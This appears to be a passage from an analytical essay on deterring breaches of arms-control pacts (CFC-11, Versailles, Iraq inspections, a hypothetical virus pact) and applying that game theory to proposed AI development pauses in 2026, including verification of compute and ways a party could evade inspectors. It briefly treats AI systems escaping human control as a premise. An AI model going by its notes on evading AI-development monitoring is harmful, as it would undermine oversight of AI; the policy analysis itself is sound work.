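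The Chinese government closed illegal plants and prosecuted offenders. Between 2018 and 2019, global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, to 52,000 tonnes a year, close to their level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China in 2019 were about 10,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 average. Exposure may not have caused all of the decline, because emissions of related chemicals in the region had started to fall a year or two earlier, which suggests that the illegal production was already declining in 2017 or 2018.

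Detection worked well here because nobody can use CFC-11 in foam without some of it escaping, and the gas lasts for decades and mixes through the whole atmosphere. Even so, about five years passed between the rise in emissions and its publication, and by then large amounts of new CFC-11 were inside foam that will leak for years. The ozone layer can tolerate that delay because the harm builds up gradually. But a well-run virus laboratory releases nothing that a distant station could measure, so outsiders might first learn of it from an epidemic.

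### Breaches that everyone can see

Iklé (1960), a strategist at RAND, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection won't deter a government from cheating unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He developed the argument the following year in the article "After Detection—What?". He distinguished responses that only restore the military balance that would have existed without the treaty from responses that also punish. A government that expects only restoration can reason, in his phrase, "heads you lose, tails we're even".

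The deterrence condition gives the same result. If A's response only takes back what B gained, L is zero and the condition becomes q ≥ 1, so restoration alone deters B only if detection is certain. To make L positive, A has to leave B worse off than if B had kept the pact. Iklé thought this would require the injured country to make a double sacrifice, spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race.

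The injured country may not be willing. If B expects A to answer a detected breach only with probability r, and to let B keep its gain otherwise, B's chance of suffering a loss is qr, and the condition becomes

qr ≥ G / (G + L).

With G at 10 and L at 5, qr must be at least 0.67. If B thinks there is only a 60% chance that A will respond, no detection system is good enough.

Iklé gave several reasons why a government might let a breach pass, and Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, reviews them in light of the following forty years. The injured government may have other plans with the cheat that it doesn't want to spoil. People around the world soon forget a breach. The cheat can also exploit weaknesses in the organisation meant to punish it. Roberts adds that treaties with many members face a further problem, because a breach may threaten only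 a few of them. For example, Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian countries showed little in Iraq's. Governments that don't want to act can also find it convenient to keep disputing the evidence.

The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* examines Iklé's question through four historical cases. Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles show how far a government can get when others see its violations and do nothing. In March 1935, Hitler announced an air force and conscription, both of which the treaty forbade. The League of Nations condemned him. Three months later, Britain signed an agreement that accepted a German fleet up to 35% the size of its own, well beyond what Versailles allowed.

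The other cases on the list are less one-sided. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty limiting missile defences prohibited one. The United States complained for six years and tied progress on other agreements to the matter. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar, which had never gone into operation. The United States could wait because an unfinished radar threatened nobody. In North Korea, laboratory analysis in 1992 indicated that the government had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The country refused a special inspection. Diplomacy slowed its programme for some years, but it tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after the inspectors' warning.

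Parties to a pact against a catastrophe should choose their response to a breach before one occurs. They could agree that a specified finding by the inspectors automatically suspends trade in certain goods, so that no government has to act first. A false alarm could trigger an automatic penalty, but starting with a mild penalty and increasing it if the accused country refuses access would reduce that risk.

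### What a reserve and a vaccine stock can do

A reserve capacity mainly gives a party more time to discover a breach while it can still respond. Suppose B's secret laboratory would give it a decisive lead after 24 months, and A would need 30 months to train scientists and catch up from nothing. A would be too late even if it discovered the laboratory on the first day. If A kept a practised team that could catch up in six months, it could discover the laboratory as late as month 18 and still respond in time. With a 10% chance of discovery each month, A would have an 85% chance of detecting the breach by then. The American safeguards of 1963 served the same purpose.

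Allowing everyone a small reserve can also reduce the temptation to cheat. Coe and Vaynman observe that an agreement limiting a country to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one limiting it to none, because a few secret weapons would matter less. The virus pact might similarly allow each country one small, inspected laboratory, so that a hidden one would give B less of a lead. But if each of the two laboratories had a 1% chance of an escape every year, the chance of at least one escape within ten years would be 18%. A permitted reserve is therefore a good idea when only one side would suffer the loss, but a poor one when the dangerous activity itself threatens everyone. In the virus case, the reserve should consist of trained people, harmless strains and the means to make vaccines quickly.

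Limits on damage are the only kind of provision that still helps after deterrence has failed. Deterrence may fail because a government miscalculates, or because no government chose to defect. Lippitz and Strait mention insubordination and technical ambiguity as possible causes of an apparent evasion. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a breach each year, a one-in-three chance that A doesn't find it in time, and a 50% chance that a breach not found in time becomes a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is then about 0.33% a year, or 15% over 50 years. A vaccine stock that halved the chance of such a breach becoming a catastrophe would reduce the 50-year risk to about 8%.

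But protection against a shared loss can make cheating more attractive. If better hospitals and vaccines meant that an escape caused a loss of 9 instead of 15, the single encounter would become a prisoner's dilemma again. A pact that might have held, with an expected loss of zero, would give way to two open laboratories and an expected loss of about 1.7 a year for each government. Hospitals are still worth having, since they help against every other epidemic. But as their protection improves, the parties will need stronger detection and penalties, because fear of the disease will do less to deter cheating.

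### What inspection gives away

Money is usually the smallest obstacle to providing for defection. The International Atomic Energy Agency spends roughly €150 million a year on nuclear inspections worldwide, far less than one large warship costs. Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is secrecy, because an inspector who confirms that a military base holds no forbidden weapons also learns how to attack it.

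In Coe and Vaynman's model, B will keep an agreement only if A is likely enough to catch it cheating, which sets a minimum level of openness. There is also a maximum, because if B is too open, A learns so much about B's weaknesses that it would rather exploit them than keep the agreement. B knows this and refuses to go past that level. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. If inspections revealed nothing about B's weaknesses, there would be no maximum, and they conclude that the two sides could then always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat.

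That conclusion is too optimistic for the virus pact. It assumes that, with perfect monitoring, A could respond to cheating as well under an agreement as without one. In their main model, A gives up nothing that it would need for a response. In the virus pact, A closes its laboratories and may lose their scientists, so it might no longer be able to respond to a breach even if perfect monitoring revealed it.

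Coe and Vaynman have strong historical evidence for the obstacle itself. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing inspectors, nearly always at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that guarded him and hid the weapons programmes. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used the visits to contact plotters. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman believe the 2003 war would have been avoided if inspection had not endangered the regime. This is hard to establish, since some American leaders wanted Saddam gone for other reasons, but the case is a good example of how being open with inspectors can be too dangerous for a regime.

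Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces because they would reveal how few supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain and other governments did limit battleships, which take years to build and are almost impossible to hide, so they could check compliance through ordinary spying without admitting inspectors.

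Negotiators can sometimes reduce what an inspection reveals. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that American and Soviet inspectors should be able to visit any missile site at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept this at its own factories. The two countries' 1987 treaty, which banned a whole class of land-based missiles, gave inspectors permanent access to much less. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman also suggest having a third party carry out inspections and report only whether a country is complying. Iraq's experience shows that this works only if the rival's spies aren't involved in the inspections.

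*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that improved monitoring tools, such as small satellites, can make agreements harder to reach if they reveal military secrets along with violations.

### Does control drive out goodwill?

People sometimes cooperate less when somebody checks on them. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld gave one player 120 points and let him pass any number of them to a second player, who received double. The second player could first require him to give at least 10 points or leave him free to choose. Players gave an average of 23 points when left free and 17.5 when facing the requirement. With a minimum of 5 points, the averages were about 25 and 12. With a minimum of 20, they were nearly equal, because the requirement made up for most of the lost goodwill. Many players said they took the minimum as a sign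 of distrust.

Mulder and colleagues (2006), in *Undermining trust and cooperation*, found a longer-lasting effect. They gave some groups a system that penalised people who did not contribute to a common good, then removed it. Afterwards, members of these groups trusted each other less and contributed less than members of groups that had never had penalties. One explanation is that people who see others cooperate under threat of a penalty conclude that they cooperate because of it.

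These findings count against control that is weak, one-sided or temporary. A small inspectorate that lapses after ten years might leave two governments less willing to trust each other than if it had never existed. The case against strong and permanent control is much weaker. Replications of Falk and Kosfeld's experiment found a smaller effect, usually not large enough to make control a mistake.

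An average is also the wrong measure for a pact against a catastrophe. Control lowered the average gift in Falk and Kosfeld's main experiment, but it raised the smallest possible gift from 0 to 10. If ten governments run virus laboratories, the danger comes from the least cooperative of them, and extra goodwill among the other nine does little to reduce it. Players also reacted less badly when the rules of the experiment imposed the minimum than when a partner singled them out for it. Governments that accept identical inspections in the same treaty are closer to the first case, although Britain and Iraq show that identical inspections may hurt one side more than the other.

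### Preparing without alarming the other side

The most serious objection to provision is that it can cause the defection it guards against, as A's sealed reserve laboratory did. Hedging can itself be a breach. Lippitz and Strait note that a government may evade a treaty on a small scale solely because it fears the other side will abandon it.

A precaution is more alarming the more it would help its owner cheat. Early-warning systems for disease would help very little. Instruments outside the other country's borders, like the stations that traced the CFC-11, reveal a violation without sending anyone inside. Third-party inspectors who answer one narrow question are somewhat more alarming. Inspectors from the rival's government are more alarming still, though both sides may accept them if the visits are limited and mutual. Trade penalties don't threaten anyone who complies, as long as the parties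 have agreed on what triggers them. A secret reserve of the forbidden capability is the worst choice.

Some precautions become much less alarming if the parties share them. In the virus example with a one-sided loss, each government's trust threshold is 0.96. Suppose each is 97% sure of the other. A then stocks vaccine for its own people, which lowers its threshold to 0.84, as before. But B realises that the vaccine would also protect A if A released the strain itself, so B's confidence in A drops to 90%. That is below B's threshold of 0.96, and the pact fails. If A gives B half of the stock, B's threshold also falls to 0.84, and 90% is enough.

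A reserve team of scientists could work on similar terms. A could declare its team, let B's scientists work in it, and invite B to set up a team that includes A's scientists. Both governments would keep the skills they need to respond to a breach, and each would have scientists on the other's team who could report if it were used for anything else. However, B's scientists would learn whatever A's team knows, including anything that would help B cheat.

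## Judging a present case: agreements to slow AI development

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems face both kinds of loss. A system could escape human control and harm every country, including the one that built it, or it could stay under control and give its owner power over everyone else. In 2026 many people inside these companies began to argue that developers should slow down together. The questions about the virus pact also apply to their proposals, in the same order.

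### What exists in December 2026

In late July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and acknowledge that the world lacks such tools (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause.

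On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match that commitment and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he also said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

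At the end of September, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", his administration's name for advanced AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

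Officials met the signatories (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX) on 3 December and set the deadlines listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January. None of these deadlines had passed in early December, so there was no record of compliance to judge.

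The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about superintelligence. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the talks would begin by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the governments had also agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Before the presidents met in Shenzhen in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue should also prevent misunderstandings and spread good practice in testing advanced models (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

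Bessent said after the meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

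None of these commitments limits how fast a company may develop its systems or how capable they may become. Since there is no slowdown to defect from, the question for now is whether a real limit would last.

### Payoffs when both kinds of loss are possible

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. But the letter would make just as much sense in a stag hunt, because a company that would exploit the others' restraint and a company that only fears exploitation both have reason to want a government to bind everyone.

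*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the choice for two states. Each either races towards superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost all economically important work, or pauses to make it safe. A racing state is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the system. If both states pause, one still wins, but safely, so a pause here is closer to very careful development than to a permanent ban.

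A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Losing control costs both states C, so C = 3 means a catastrophe three times as bad as a safe win is good. Let q be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and let σ measure how uncertain the race is. The state does best to pause alongside a pausing rival when

C > (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1,

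and to pause even while its rival races when

C > (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1.

If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1, these formulas give the following thresholds.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | 50% | 73% | 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses if the other pauses** | C above 1.6 | above 0.4 | always |
| **Follower pauses if the other pauses** | above 1.6 | above 2.8 | above 3.6 |
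| **Leader pauses even if the other races** | above 8.9 | above 4.3 | above 1.4 |
| **Follower pauses even if the other races** | above 8.9 | above 13.4 | above 16.4 |

When two states are equals, both race if C is below 1.6, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt, called Trust, and the trust threshold falls from about 79% at C = 2 to 20% at C = 5. If C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, which is called Safe Harmony.

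The last column contains the fourth situation, Subversion. When C is between 1.4 and 3.6, a leader with an 88% chance of winning is frightened enough to pause whatever the follower does. The follower races because the leader's pause gives it a chance it would otherwise lack. A leader that relied on bare trust would be in the same position. When C is above 3.6, a leader with the same lead still pauses, but the follower then prefers to pause too, so trust is unnecessary.

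This is the best argument that shared danger makes restraint self-interested, even without goodwill. Restraint also becomes easier if winning matters less. Lowering W to 0.7 reduces the first threshold between equals from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling σ has about the same effect, because a state that isn't sure of winning has less reason to take the risk.

The 15%, though, is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues chose with the help of surveys, including one in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. With a risk of 5%, two equal states would race until C reached 2.9. The assumed risk also determines how much speed a state gains by racing, and there is no obvious reason why the two should move together. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition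 on superintelligence.

Governments act according to their own estimates of C. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, but much of their evidence on governments dates from 2023 and 2024, including an executive order on AI safety that Trump has since revoked. According to VOA, Trump said in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good" but needed watching. His estimate of C is probably well below those of the people who signed the letter.

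The companies are not in Safe Harmony either, because a company that preferred to slow down regardless of what its rivals did would not need to ask the US government for help.

### Would winning be final?

Repeated dealings can support restraint if the parties expect enough of them. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump has two years left in office. The technology may shorten the relationship further. If a government sees a 25% chance each year of somebody building a system that ends the contest, its discount factor cannot exceed 0.75. With the running example's payoffs and a one-sided loss of 20, cooperation at even odds required a discount factor of 0.92. A successful pause would make such a system less likely, so the parties could expect a longer relationship and would have more reason to continue the pause, but they would have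 to start it before they had that reason.

Whether a breach of a pause could be final depends on how much power a lead in AI would give. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first country to control human-level AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. They doubt it partly because very advanced AI might easily defeat a country with today's AI but not one that was only slightly behind, and because turning software into military strength also takes weapons and factories.

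Rivals can also shorten a lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, while level five would be needed to stop a theft that a powerful state had made a top priority. A country that was falling behind could steal the leading model, train its own model on the leading model's outputs, sabotage data centres or even bomb them. These possibilities make victory less decisive, but some of them would themselves be catastrophes.

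An obvious objection is that AI systems may soon do AI research themselves, so a lead of a few months could grow very quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also increase the chance that nobody stays in control. That is a good reason to avoid a race, but it does not show that a government would fail to win one. They call their considerations inconclusive, which seems right.

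Their payoff tables begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing while the other side holds back is worth 4 (T), mutual restraint 3 (R), mutual racing 2 (P), and restraint while the other side races 0 (S). They lower P to 1 because racing is dangerous, and T to 3 because winning may not be decisive. They conclude that racing no longer dominates restraint.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. With these numbers, if its rival holds back, a government gets 3 whether or not it races. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse, and holding back is equally good only if the government is certain that its rival will hold back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers to show only an order of preference, and they argue that cooperation brings further benefits. If those benefits raised R to 4, the trust threshold would be 50%.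 They take no position on whether a government should race against a rival that is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to do so.

### Six companies or two governments

All six signatories of the White House accord are American, so it does not bind Chinese developers. Zuckerberg's reply to Amodei suggests that even among the six, at least one leading company sees less need for a slowdown than the others do. In the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic party decides for everyone. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding countries to their model would make a pause harder to sustain.

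If the United States and China each used domestic law to hold its own companies to a limit, an agreement among a dozen developers would become one between two governments. The United States has already shown some ability to do this. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. In both cases the government controlled who could use a finished model. Controlling what a company trains inside its own data centres would be harder, and so far the accord leaves that to the companies and the auditors they hire.

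### How companies kept their earlier promises

In 2023 the leading American AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and others joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored the public conduct of 16 companies against these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may have had good security that they did not describe in public, but security that rivals don't know about does little to reassure them.

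At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks and to say when a model would be too dangerous to develop or release. Twelve had done so by late 2025. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They measure the quality of the promises, and a company can fully keep a weak promise. Good compliance would then be weak evidence that the company would accept a real sacrifice, as with the treaties that Downs and his colleagues studied.

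Some frameworks include a plan for defection by others. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision, and judge that relaxing would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause. Anthropic reasoned that it would add little to the risk if a rival had already created it.

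This company policy is a form of conditional cooperation, but it is a poor deterrent because a careless company loses little when OpenAI weakens its safeguards, while everyone else faces more danger. The same is true when one government reopens its virus laboratories because another has.

The clauses could also spread a single lapse through the industry. If each of six companies independently has a 10% chance of weakening its safeguards in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 47%. If the other five always followed, all six would end up with safeguards as weak as those of the least careful company. OpenAI's conditions make this less likely, but OpenAI decides whether they are met.

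Anthropic went further in February 2026. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped the promise in its original 2023 policy to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. No rival had given Anthropic enough assurance to make the promise safe to keep.

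There is a reasonable case for the change. A company with a large lead loses less by pausing, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues, and a careful company that falls behind may lose its influence over how others behave. But Anthropic has to judge for itself whether its lead is significant, when it would lose the most by pausing. If its rivals reason the same way, nobody will pause when the race is close. Preemption is also most likely when rivals are nearly equal, so an agreement would be most useful then.

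### A pause that gets harder to keep

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much harder it would become to deter a breach during a 36-month pause between two countries, one six months behind the other.

The follower makes progress by doing its own research and learning from the leader's work. At first, 81% of its progress comes from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

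Both countries stop making their systems more capable but keep building data centres. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Because of diminishing returns, each country's research capacity doubles only once a year. A follower that starts to cheat later in the pause therefore has more chips to use. It needs 12 months to catch up if it starts on the first day, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two. After two years, the leader has lost more than half of its response window, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

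The next step is to find how much inspection would deter a cheat. In the letters used here, Gan's example has T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1 and S = 0.6. A country that cheats gets T if it succeeds, but only P if the other side finds out in time and restarts its own programme. By the deterrence condition, it does better to comply when the chance of timely discovery is at least

(T − R) / (T − P) = 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%.

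If inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, their chance of discovering it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). This chance reaches 32% when mw is about 0.383, which means a rate of 0.032 a month for a 12-month window or 0.067 a month for a 5.7-month window.

Finally, both countries must prefer cooperation with inspections to an open race. Gan assumes that inspecting at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Before that reduction, cooperation gives each country 1.5 more than an open race, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. At that rate, deterrence needs a window of at least 0.383 / 0.056, or 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, a higher inspection rate could still deter cheating, but both countries would prefer an open race.

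The date moves a great deal when the inputs change.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries must do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader's own cheating also gets faster | 12.4 |
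| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | never |

Unlike the other dates, month 31.8 marks the point at which the game stops applying, not a failure of deterrence. Only 4.2 months of the pause remain then, which is how long the follower would need to catch up. If the follower started cheating any later, it could not overtake the leader before the leader restarted on schedule.

Gan chose most of these inputs rather than measuring them. He says he had no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and to control of the technology, and the cost of inspection is also illustrative. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The leader's temptation to cheat depends on a window that Gan sets at 12 months. Inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm and never reveal a military secret. The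 model's dates therefore can't be used to estimate how long a real treaty would last. The direction of the effect is more reliable because it follows from the growth of computing power and holds in every variation Gan tries that starts with a response window.

The minimum rate of inspection that deters cheating would still leave the parties badly protected, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing this to 10% at the start of the pause would require a rate of about 0.19 a month, more than three times what either country would pay for.

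Gan also assumes that being overtaken is itself a disaster. In his example, a leader that waited out the whole pause while the follower cheated would fall behind, but after restarting it would still be the first to build the most advanced system, in month 39.6. If only the final result mattered, the follower's breach would not change who won.

The credibility of the threat to restart also depends on how dangerous a race would be. In the main example, an open race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, but the scenario from which Gan takes his technical assumptions implies about 80%. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably kill it, so its threat is not credible, just as the frightened government's was not in the virus example. Safety research eventually lowers the risk of a race enough to make the threat credible, but cooperation can then be supported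 only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk is 28% instead, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the countries stop paying for inspection almost at once.

These results suggest that long pauses would be hard to sustain. The AI Futures Project's own proposal, Plan A, includes a five-year pause. Under assumptions like Gan's, the parties would have to stop building data centres, make inspection much cheaper, or agree on a response other than racing. A limit on new chips would address the cause most directly, though the parties would have to verify that limit too.

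### What inspectors could check

Large AI systems currently need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use as much power as a town. These data centres are easier to find than a virus laboratory. The chips come from a few manufacturers, so a government could compare sales with declared stocks, and it could use satellites to look for undeclared data centres.

It is harder to know what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. If one method failed, another might still reveal a violation. But many of the necessary technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested.

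James Petrie and colleagues (2025) propose one such technology in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. A small processor, sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case, would monitor how the chip was used. It could confirm that a training run had stayed below an agreed size without revealing the model or the data, and could also enforce the limit. This would help with the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, because an inspector would learn little except whether the other side was complying. Both governments would still have to trust the design, and chips already in use would lack the processor.

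Inspectors would find it much harder to check ideas. A researcher who finds a more efficient way to train a model can get the same result with fewer chips, and may not need unusual equipment to discover it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and methods for spreading training across many sites could eventually make large data centres unnecessary for progress beyond the current frontier. Inspectors who monitored only large sites would then miss the most important violations, as inspectors did in Iraq. In Gan's terms, efficient algorithms would shorten the response window, just as new chips do.

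The arrangements that exist in December 2026 fall far short of this. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, and the published milestones include no penalty for a bad report. The channel between Washington and Beijing may help two governments that want to cooperate clear up an accident or a false alarm, but it would not reveal a secret programme. If the parties added only a limit on development to these arrangements, they would be relying on something close to bare trust.

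### Who would refuse, and who would gain

Critics say that rivals would never accept a limit. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research organisation, which argued that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that the head of Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, soon after thousands of people signed a call to prohibit it. This argument is strong against a slowdown by one country but weaker against a mutual one, since the same Chinese investment would give the United States a reason to want China bound by a limit too.

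Current politics support the critics. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Days before the summit in Shenzhen, his government tightened restrictions on China's access to the technology behind AI, and China threatened countermeasures. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs on AI chips among the main threats to the truce between the two countries.

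The chip restrictions are a kind of provision for defection, because a follower with fewer chips takes longer to catch up. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens it to 14.9 months. Better security at American companies might therefore delay a follower more than the restrictions do, and it would look less like an attempt to hold China back.

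Other critics suspect that a slowdown would mainly serve the companies that are already ahead. Whether it would depends largely on how the limit is designed. A ceiling on the most advanced systems would let weaker companies catch up until they reached it. A freeze on everyone's development, like the mutual pause in Gan's model, would preserve the current ranking, and a leading company could use it to protect its market. Google could also afford expensive audits more easily than a new company could.

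A leading company that profits from a freeze has less reason to break it, so a selfish motive does not make its promise less reliable. The followers, however, may refuse to join, or join and cheat. In Gan's main example, each of the two countries expects half the control over the technology, whether they cooperate or race openly. If the leader could expect 60%, the follower would gain less from the agreement, and cooperation could be sustained only until month 2.9.
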